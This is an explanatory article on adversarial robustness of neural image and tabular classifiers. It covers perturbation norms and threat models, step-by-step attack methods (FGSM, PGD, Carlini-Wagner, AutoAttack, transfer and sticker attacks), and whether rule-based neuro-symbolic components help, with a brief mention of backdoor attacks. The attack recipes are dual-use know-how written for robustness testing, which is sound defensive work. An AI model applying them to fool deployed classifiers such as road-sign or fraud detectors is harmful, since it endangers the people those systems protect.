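# Adversarial robustness of neural classifiers under input perturbation, and whether rule-based components improve it

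## Adversarial perturbations and hybrid classifiers: the basics

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker makes to a classifier's input, within a stated limit, to cause an error. The change can be too slight for a person to notice in an image, or it may alter a few fields in a tabular record such as a credit application. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe such perturbed inputs as widespread across model architectures and applications. Their examples include stop signs that a vision system mistakes for speed limit signs.

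A hybrid classifier combines a neural network with explicit rules, such as "a stop sign is red and octagonal". Many papers call such systems neuro-symbolic. Some designers hope the rules will make the classifier harder to fool.

### Classifier, loss and input gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class. For example, the input might be a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph of a stop sign. Each pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, so the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which practitioners usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A neural network computes the scores from this list using its weights, which are numbers learned during training. The scores might be 0.90 for "stop", 0.07 for "speed limit" and 0.03 for "yield". The predicted label is the class with the highest score.

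The loss is a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the true label. A common choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the true class's score. For the stop sign it is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. If the score for "stop" fell to 0.10, the loss would rise to about 2.30.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has 3,072 derivatives, one for each brightness value, and each gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. If the derivative for one value is +2, raising that value by 0.01 adds about 0.02 to the loss.

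*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) gives the input gradient for several kinds of classifier. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights, which makes it easy to see how small changes add up. Suppose a linear classifier computes its stop-sign score with 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. An attacker who moves every brightness value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Steps of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, with a typical net effect of about 0.017, some 55 times smaller. Deep networks are not linear, but they behave roughly linearly over a small enough range.

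### Perturbation, noise, corruption and poisoning

For an image x with true label y and a classifier f, a change δ is an adversarial perturbation if f(x) = y, f(x + δ) ≠ y, and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. The brightness values of x + δ must also stay within the valid range. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives much the same definition and adds that the two images can look identical to the human eye.

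Random noise as large as an adversarial perturbation can do almost no harm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured the difference on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. One of their networks misread about 2% of the unaltered test digits. For each digit, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network err. These changes, with a root mean square of 0.062 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 16 of 255 brightness levels), raised the error to 100%. Random Gaussian noise of size 0.06 left the error at 2.2%. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network classified about half of them correctly.

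Natural corruptions, such as fog, blur and dirt on a lens, may alter an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, but nobody chooses them to fool the classifier. A test with fog therefore measures average accuracy over a sample of foggy images, while an adversarial test searches for the worst image within the perturbation budget. A good result on one is no evidence about the other. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), who built a road-sign classifier with rules, accordingly treat natural corruptions as a separate category in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*.

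Poisoning tampers with the training data, so it happens before the classifier is fully trained. An adversarial perturbation changes only the input to a trained classifier, not its training data or weights. A backdoor attack changes both the training data and the input. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch, to some training images, often with a false label, and later gives the trained model an input with the same trigger.

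### Measuring the size of a change

A budget needs a norm, the rule for turning a list of changes into one number. Three norms are common. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L0 norm is the number of values that changed.

Consider an image of only three grey pixels, with brightness 120, 200 and 64, and an attacker who turns them into 126, 200 and 56. The changes are +6, 0 and −8. The largest is 8, so the L∞ norm is 8. The L2 norm is √(36 + 0 + 64) = 10, and the L0 norm is 2. Here is the same change beside two others:

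| Change in brightness levels | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+6, 0, −8) | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| (+8, +8, +8) | 8 | 13.9 | 3 |
| (0, 0, +20) | 20 | 20 | 1 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, the L∞ and L2 values are 255 times smaller and the L0 values stay the same. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows the changes in the top two rows but not the single-pixel change of 20 levels. An L0 budget of one pixel allows only the single-pixel change. L∞ budgets therefore suit faint changes spread over the whole image, while L0 budgets suit a few conspicuous dots.

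For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual perturbation budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a preprint by an independent researcher, traces this convention to Madry and colleagues' work on adversarial training, in which a model trains on perturbed inputs generated against itself. Talluri also objects to testing only one norm. In tests with his own tool, strong models did 23.5 percentage points worse on their worst attack type than on average across types. The exact figure deserves some caution, but a model's robustness under one norm clearly does not establish how robust it is under another.

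### The threat model

A claim of robustness holds only against a particular attacker, described by a threat model that specifies what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is the usual reference for threat-model vocabulary, and NIST lists the March 2025 edition. It classifies attacks on predictive systems by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's objectives, capabilities and knowledge. Adversarial perturbations fall under "evasion", in which the attacker controls the test data of a model already in use and aims to cause wrong predictions, which the taxonomy calls an integrity violation. Attacks that aim to take a system out of service or extract private data fall into other categories.

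Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which may be the full scores or only the predicted label. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box access, but Vassilev and colleagues note that assuming it tests a system against the worst case. Keeping a model secret also protects it less than it may seem to, because perturbations carry over from one model to another. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations made for their digit network to a size of 0.1, the same images caused 98% error in a network with a different architecture and 43% in one trained on entirely different digit images. Random noise of that size caused under 3% error in all of these networks.

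The budget and its norm together define which changes the attacker may make to an input. Biggio and colleagues increase the budget, the maximum permitted distance, step by step and record how the classifier's performance declines. They also insist that the distance should reflect how much a change disadvantages the attacker. For example, a spammer can replace only so many words before the message loses its point.

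An attacker's goal may be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack on the stop sign succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the label the attacker picked, such as "speed limit". Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, calls these goals error-generic and error-specific. Targeted attacks are harder, so interpreting an attack success rate requires knowing which goal it refers to.

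A complete threat model can be as short as "white-box, untargeted, L∞, ε = 8/255". Such a model is a convention for comparing defences and only loosely describes real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of gradient-based optimisation.

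### History

The problem is older than deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 attacks on the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial inputs by gradient-based optimisation. Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines and small neural networks that screened PDF files for malware, and found them easy to evade. Szegedy and colleagues attacked deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". Attacks and defences have changed a great deal since, but the problem is still posed as an optimisation over the input, subject to a limit on its distance from the original.

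### Where the rules sit in a hybrid classifier

"Neuro-symbolic" covers designs with little in common. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning and groups them by when the symbolic methods are applied. About 29% extract rules from a trained network to explain it. Another 26% inject knowledge during training, most often to make outputs obey constraints or to improve robustness, and the remaining 45% build rules and network into one architecture. Evaluation practices also varied widely across the studies, so results from different papers can seldom be compared directly. For robustness, it helps to ask more specifically where in the computation a rule can affect the prediction.

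A designer can build a rule into the training loss by adding a penalty that grows as the network's outputs depart from the rule. For the rule "a stop sign is red and octagonal", if the network gives "stop" a score of 0.9 and "octagonal" a score of 0.2, the penalty might be the difference, 0.7. Training then favours weights whose outputs agree with the rule. The rule is not used after training, so the deployed model is an ordinary network with different weights than it would have had without the rule.

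A rule can also compute the label. In this design, the network predicts only attributes, which are properties that people can name, such as colour and shape. The rule then assigns a label based on those attributes, such as "stop" for a sign predicted to be red and octagonal. An attacker can change the label only by changing a predicted attribute.

Another design uses rules to cross-check the outputs of separate models. One network classifies the sign as a whole, a second model detects only octagons, and a third might detect red. Gürel and colleagues connect such models in a probabilistic graph, in which each rule has a learned weight, and choose the label with the highest probability given all the outputs. Because the octagon rule is weighted, failing to detect an octagon makes "stop" less likely but doesn't exclude it.

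For tabular data, rules can restrict which records count as valid. In a credit record, for example, the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts. Suppose a record shows 9 open accounts out of 12, and an attack algorithm built for images raises the 9 to 13. The altered record may fool the classifier, but it is impossible, and a one-line check would reject it. A feasible perturbation has to satisfy the rule, perhaps by raising both numbers. Testers can use the same rule to exclude impossible records from a robustness test, and a deployed system can use it to reject them. Biggio and colleagues met a similar restriction in PDF files, where an attacker cannot feasibly remove content, and adding it may change several features at once.

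### Why rules might help, and why they might not

The argument for adding rules is that they can expose predictions that contradict known facts. Gürel and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes a rectangular speed limit sign for a stop sign. Stop signs are octagonal, so if an octagon detector finds no octagon, the system can try to correct the prediction. To succeed, an attacker would have to fool both the sign network and the octagon detector with a single perturbation within the same budget.

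A rule may not improve robustness, because it doesn't operate on the image of the sign directly. It takes "red" and "octagonal" from a network, which has an input gradient that an attacker can use, like any other network. Teso (2020), in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, showed with a small calculation that a correct rule can reduce robustness. Two images show the digits 1 and 4, and the system applies the rule that the digits, each between 1 and 4, add up to 5. For the left image, the network gives probability 0.9 to "1" and 0.1 to "2". For the right image, it gives each digit about 0.25, with "4" slightly ahead. The system correctly answers (1, 4) with or without the rule.

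Now an attacker perturbs the left image so that its probabilities swap to 0.1 for "1" and 0.9 for "2". Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4), with one digit wrong. The rule excludes that pair, so the system instead answers (2, 3), the most probable pair that adds up to 5. Both digits are now wrong, and the system assigns this answer a probability of about 0.9.

The outcome depends largely on the right-hand image, which the network was undecided about. If the network instead assigns 0.97 to "4" and 0.01 to each other digit there, under the same attack, the pair (1, 4) has weight 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.097 and the pair (2, 3) has weight 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, so the rule restores the right answer. In this example, the rule corrects the error when the network favours one digit over the other more strongly in the untouched image than in the attacked one. Otherwise, it spreads the error to the untouched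 image. An attacker who knows the rule can target both images.

Consistency is also a weaker property than correctness. The rule about stop signs excludes "stop, but not octagonal", but it does not exclude a stop sign whose every attribute an attacker has shifted to match a speed limit sign. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) reports this pattern for backdoors in four reasoning tasks. The symbolic layer could reject target outputs that broke the rules, but targets compatible with the rules remained vulnerable, and the neural part still learned the trigger. Backdoors involve poisoned training data, so the finding does not transfer directly to perturbations of a finished model's input. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) studies such input perturbations, altering traffic-sign images to affect concepts and rules.

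This objection applies only partly to rules on tabular records, because a rule such as "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts" is checked directly against the numbers in the record, without a neural network in between. However, an attacker can still search for a change that causes a misclassification while satisfying the rules.

The disagreement over separate detectors is about how their errors are related. Gürel and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, adding auxiliary models and rules improves a weighted average of accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. Their analysis assumes that, for a given true label, the models err independently of one another on both kinds of input. This assumption is more plausible for a smudge on the lens than for an attacker who optimises one perturbation against all the detectors together. Only experiments can show whether such an attacker succeeds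 within a realistic budget.

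## Constructing perturbations for images

Most attacks on image classifiers either search within a fixed budget ε for the change that raises the loss most, or search for the smallest change that causes an error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take the first approach, and the Carlini-Wagner attack takes the second. All three date from 2014 to 2017, and testers now use them mainly as quick checks or as parts of stronger attacks. They usually start with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from 2020. Talluri describes it as the basis of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

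### One gradient step: FGSM

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced FGSM as a fast way to perturb an image with a single gradient computation. The attacker computes the input gradient, discards everything except the sign of each derivative, and moves every brightness value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

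Here x is the image, y its true label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the input gradient. Only the sign of each derivative matters, so +2 and +0.001 both produce a change of +ε. The L∞ norm measures only the largest change, so changing every value by ε stays within the same limit as changing one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attacker then clips the result to the valid brightness range. For a targeted attack, the attacker moves against the gradient of the loss for the desired label.

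On a linear classifier, no change within the budget shifts the score further than the one FGSM finds. With n input values whose weights have mean absolute size m, the shift is ε·m·n. This formula gives the shift of 0.96 in the earlier stop-sign example, where no pixel value moved by more than 0.031. For the same budget and mean weight size, the shift grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its score would shift by about 47.

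Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both tests used a perturbation budget of 0.25, or about 64 of 255 brightness levels. This is far above 8/255, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so they stay readable under such changes.

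Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks are piecewise linear, and the paper found that a path in the FGSM direction crosses more of the linear pieces than a path in a random direction. But in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target class's raw score changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, since a path may cross many pieces with similar slopes.

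A single gradient is a good guide for small perturbations but becomes less reliable as they grow. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet experiment in which FGSM caused an error of about 63 to 69% at budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. Every perturbation allowed at 2 levels is also allowed at 32, so a better search would have made far more use of the larger budget.

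### Many steps: PGD

PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack of the following years. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the input gradient there and move every value by a step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
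3. Project the result back into the budget and the valid brightness range.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a set number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

As a formula, with Π for the projection, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

For the L∞ norm, projection clips each value to within ε of its original. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the version for other norms, which replaces the sign of the gradient with the steepest direction for that norm. For L2, this direction is the gradient divided by its length, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives (0.6, 0.8), whereas the L∞ version would give (1, 1). If a perturbation is longer than ε, the L2 projection scales it down to length ε.

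PGD uses a random start and restarts because the loss has many local maxima within the budget, and a single run may end at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around single images. The maxima lay far apart, but their loss values were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for the cross-entropy loss they studied, but it did not account for how much an attacker can gain by changing the loss.

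### Two PGD steps by hand

Take a classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score

s = 10·x₁·x₂ − 4.5·x₂ + 0.22

and answers "stop" if s is positive and "speed limit" otherwise. The input is (0.5, 0.5), the true label is "stop", and s = 0.47, so the answer is correct. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.1, which confines both inputs to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Raising the loss here means lowering s. The derivative of s is 10·x₂ with respect to x₁, and 10·x₁ − 4.5 with respect to x₂.

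At the starting point, the derivatives are 5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so FGSM lowers both inputs by the full 0.1, to (0.4, 0.4). The score there is 0.02, and the classifier still outputs "stop".

PGD with a step size of 0.06 and, for simplicity, no random start first moves to (0.44, 0.44), where s = 0.176. The derivatives there are 4.4 and −0.1. The second has changed sign, so the attacker lowers x₁ again but raises x₂, which gives (0.38, 0.50). Since 0.38 is outside the budget, the projection moves it back to 0.40. At (0.40, 0.50) the score is −0.03, and the classifier outputs "speed limit". Two more steps would reach (0.40, 0.60), where the score is −0.08, the lowest value within the budget.

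### The smallest successful change: Carlini-Wagner

Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack succeeded on every image.

It is a targeted attack, and in its L2 form the attacker minimises a sum of two terms:

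‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change δ. The second is a penalty f, weighted by a constant c, for not yet having reached the target label t:

f(x′) = max(highest Zᵢ(x′) among the other classes − Z_t(x′), −κ)

The Z values are logits, the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. If the target's logit is 4, the highest other logit is 7, and κ is 0, the penalty is 3. It falls to 0 once the target's logit matches the highest other logit, and after that the optimiser can lower the objective only by shrinking the perturbation. With a positive κ, the optimiser continues until the target's logit exceeds the highest other logit by κ, which produces a larger perturbation but a more confident misclassification.

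On MNIST, values of the constant c below 0.1 rarely produced a success, while values above 1 always did but with larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, rerunning the whole optimisation for each value. The widely available implementation described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) keeps a new image only if its penalty is zero and it lies closer to the original than the best found so far. To keep brightness values valid without clipping, the attacker writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises over w.

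The attack takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared variants of it, they used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 iterations each, or up to 200,000 gradient computations for one image. The perturbations it finds are so small that rounding to whole brightness levels can undo them. They therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding, and when rounding spoils it, they repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

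Their comparison of seven penalty functions has remained useful for longer than the attack itself. Cross-entropy, until then the usual choice, performed worst, producing changes about three times as large as those from the best function. Near the original image, a confident network's probabilities hardly respond to small changes, so the penalty's weight c must be very large for the search to make progress. Further out, the gradient grows steeply, and the same c makes the penalty far outweigh the size of the change.

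In results tables, "CW" often means only this logit-based loss, maximised by PGD within a fixed budget, as Mądry and colleagues used it.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that papers often overstated robustness because PGD was poorly tuned or was the only attack used. Its AutoAttack method runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts a classifier as not robust on an image if any of them succeeds.

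**Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** adapts the step size, which PGD keeps fixed. It begins with a large step of 2ε to explore the whole budget. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks progress at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than 75% of the updates since the last check raised the loss, or if it left the step unchanged at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After halving the step, it resumes from the best point found so far. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous move as momentum.

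**Targeted Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss** deals with the weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives the true class a logit of 10 and the next two classes 6 and 2. If its designer multiplies all logits by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the gap of 4 becomes 400. The probability of the second class is then about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The cross-entropy gradient vanishes, and PGD has no direction to follow. The DLR loss divides one difference of logits by another:

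DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

In the example it is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. Croce and Hein observed the problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss. The numerator contains z_y − z_t, where t is the target class, and the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits replaces the third-highest logit in the denominator. The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. An untargeted search may keep heading for one class that it cannot reach within the budget, so separate runs ensure that other classes are tried too. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 48.41% under untargeted Auto-PGD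 with DLR and 35.93% under the targeted version. The targeted loss needs a fourth-highest logit, so classifiers with only two or three classes must be tested with another loss.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces **FAB**, which does not require a chosen budget or step size. Like Carlini-Wagner, it searches for the smallest change that alters the label, but it needs far less computation. At each iteration, the attacker treats the classifier as linear around the current point and computes where the nearest boundary with another class would lie. The attacker projects both the current point and the original image onto that boundary, then takes a weighted mix of the two projections as the next point, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary. Including the original image's projection keeps the search from drifting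 away from the original. Once the label changes, the attacker moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and searches from there for a closer crossing.

In the two-input example, the linear estimate of the L∞ distance to the boundary is the score divided by the sum of the derivatives' absolute values, 0.47/(5 + 0.5), or about 0.085. The true distance is slightly larger, 0.087, because the classifier is not quite linear. Since FAB returns a distance for each image, one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas PGD needs a new run for each budget. Multiplying the logits by a constant does not affect FAB's result. AutoAttack runs FAB in a targeted form, again for nine classes, because the untargeted form takes too much computation on datasets with 100 or 1,000 classes.

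**Square Attack** uses no gradients, so it can work where gradients are absent or misleading. It randomly changes square patches of the image within the perturbation budget, queries the classifier with the result, and keeps a change if it moves the classifier's scores closer to an error. In AutoAttack, it can make up to 5,000 queries per image.

The table gives the percentage of test images that five CIFAR-10 models still classified correctly under each attack in Croce and Hein's tests. The budget was 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Each model is named after the researchers who proposed it.

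| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |

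The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a percentage point of each other on Mądry's model, so a good PGD run would have been enough. Testing Pang's model with only the cross-entropy loss would have given a robust accuracy of 89%, when its actual robust accuracy is zero. FAB failed completely on Xiao's model, where Square Attack did best. Wang and Zhang's model has a lower robust accuracy under the combined attacks than under any single attack, because different attacks broke different images.

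AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 models, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The exception differed by only 0.03 points, and its original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 iterations. Of the four attacks in AutoAttack, targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss was the most dependable. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind.

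Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and later work supports their caution. Talluri cites a study in which the Margin Decomposition attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack's settings are also fixed in advance and not tailored to a particular defence, so an unusual defence may need to be tested with an adaptive attack as well.

Classifiers whose predictions involve chance, for instance through random internal starting values, need a modified version of AutoAttack. In this version, Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each point before taking a step, and Square Attack evaluates each change by its average effect over 20 predictions. FAB is omitted because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness restores the correct prediction. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomised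 AutoAttack with 20 gradient samples as its main test, and adds PGD with five restarts, a separate Square Attack and perturbations transferred from another network.

### Choosing the settings

A tester first fixes the norm and the budget, because they define what the test measures. For CIFAR-10, Habibi and colleagues use the common budgets of 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. For MNIST the L∞ budget is usually 0.3, and Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests used 4/255 in L∞ and 3 in L2. Budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. An L∞ perturbation that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget.

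Testing with a very large budget can reveal a faulty attack. An attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry and colleagues point out that an earlier paper, which tested only with FGSM, reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

Step size and number of steps need to be chosen together, because their product limits how far the attack can move. Ten steps of 0.5/255 cover at most 5/255, so they cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget from the original image. Twenty steps of 2/255, the strongest setting that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, cover up to 40/255, which is enough to cross the budget and change direction. If the success rate still rises when the tester adds steps, the attack had too few. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy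 under FGSM, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty, so stopping at seven would have overstated its robustness by at least four points.

Habibi and colleagues run PGD with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps for this reason. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) increases the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 and reports only a marginal further drop. Results that level off suggest that the attack has enough steps, but it may still be weak for other reasons. Croce and Hein ran PGD with seven fixed step sizes for 1,000 iterations each, and the loss tended to level off below the value that Auto-PGD reached.

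Restarts can find errors that extra steps miss. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then added 1,000 restarts and lowered it to 52.9%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because he used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST, where 20 restarts of 40 steps reduced accuracy to 90.4%, compared with 91.8% for a single run of 100 steps, though the restarts took eight times as much computation.

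Restarts may affect comparisons between models less than absolute success rates. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeated its PGD tests on image models with three random starts per image. Attack success rates rose for all the models, but those with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as the standard ones. Restarts can also make a randomised classifier seem less robust than it is if the tester counts any single error as a success, because such a classifier will eventually misclassify even an unperturbed image if it is submitted often enough. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* avoids this by estimating the probability of a correct prediction.

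The choice of loss deserves more attention than it usually gets. Over the 43 L∞ models in Croce and Hein's comparison, replacing the best fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD under cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy from 54.84% to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss in Auto-PGD lowered it further, to 48.53%. A large difference in robust accuracy between losses on the same model suggests that at least one attack is failing.

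A tester may also use targeted attacks to search for any misclassification, counting every wrong label as a success, as AutoAttack does. The resulting success rate is not comparable with one measured under a threat model in which the attacker must produce a specific label.

### Attacks without access to the model

In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot compute the target model's gradients trains or downloads a surrogate network for the same task, runs PGD on the surrogate, and submits the resulting images to the target. Carlini and Wagner note that the attacker can also train the surrogate on the target's outputs for inputs the attacker chooses.

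The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the surrogate. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven PGD steps on the network itself, to 64.2% under perturbations made on a separately trained copy with the same adversarial training, and to 86.0% under perturbations made on a copy with ordinary training only. A tester who had tried only the last surrogate might have thought the network almost immune. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues also found that perturbations made on an adversarially trained network caused 40.9% error in an ordinary one, while those made on the ordinary network caused 19.6% error in the adversarially trained one. Carlini and Wagner recommend raising κ for transfer attacks, because a perturbation that fools the surrogate by a wide margin is more likely to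 fool the target too.

Query attacks need no surrogate. Some attackers estimate the gradient by changing inputs slightly and observing how the scores change, but estimating all 3,072 derivatives for a small image one at a time takes thousands of queries per step. Square Attack avoids these gradient queries by using random search, but it still requires the scores. An attacker who sees only the predicted label needs a different method, typically one that starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

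### Physical attacks

A sticker on a stop sign changes only a small area of the camera's image, but can change that area as much as the sticker's colours allow. Suppose the sticker covers 6 by 6 pixels of a 32-by-32 image and changes each of the 108 brightness values there by 0.6. The change has an L∞ size of 0.6, about 19 times the usual budget of 8/255, and an L2 size of about 6.2, more than 12 times the usual 0.5. It is small only in the L0 norm, at 36 of 1,024 pixels.

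The sticker must also keep working as the car approaches, at different angles and in different light, whereas a digital perturbation has to fool the classifier on only one exact image. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which images with small digital perturbations could still fool a classifier after being photographed. But robust accuracy at 8/255 does not directly measure robustness to stickers, so a tester who is worried about them has to specify the area, position and colours the attacker may use and search within those limits.

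## Constructing perturbations for tabular records

A tabular classifier takes a record, such as a loan application, as input in the form of a row of values in named columns. An attacker can compute the classifier's input gradient as for an image, but FGSM or PGD will usually turn the record into one that no applicant could submit. Attacks on tabular data therefore need a way to keep the record feasible. The methods differ mainly in where the feasibility rules come from and when the attacker applies them.

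### Why image attacks do not carry over

Brightness values in an image share one scale, but in a tabular record a loan amount may vary by tens of thousands and a number of accounts by a few dozen. Testers therefore rescale the columns before setting a perturbation budget, and the scaling method affects how large a change the budget allows. With a budget of 0.1, min-max scaling, which maps each column's range to 0–1, allows a change of a tenth of the range, while standardisation, which divides by the standard deviation, allows a tenth of a standard deviation. For a column with a range of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000, these are changes of 1,000 and 200.

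Categorical features cause a different problem, because a gradient step can produce values that match no category. Networks usually receive these features in one-hot form, with one column per category, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. If a loan can run for 36 or 60 months, a 36-month loan is encoded as (1, 0). A gradient step might change this to (0.95, 0.05), which represents neither term.

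The attacker also cannot change some columns. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark for fraud and credit-risk models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that a borrower can influence self-reported fields such as income or loan purpose but cannot edit credit bureau records. Other columns depend on each other, such as the numbers of open and total accounts in a credit record.

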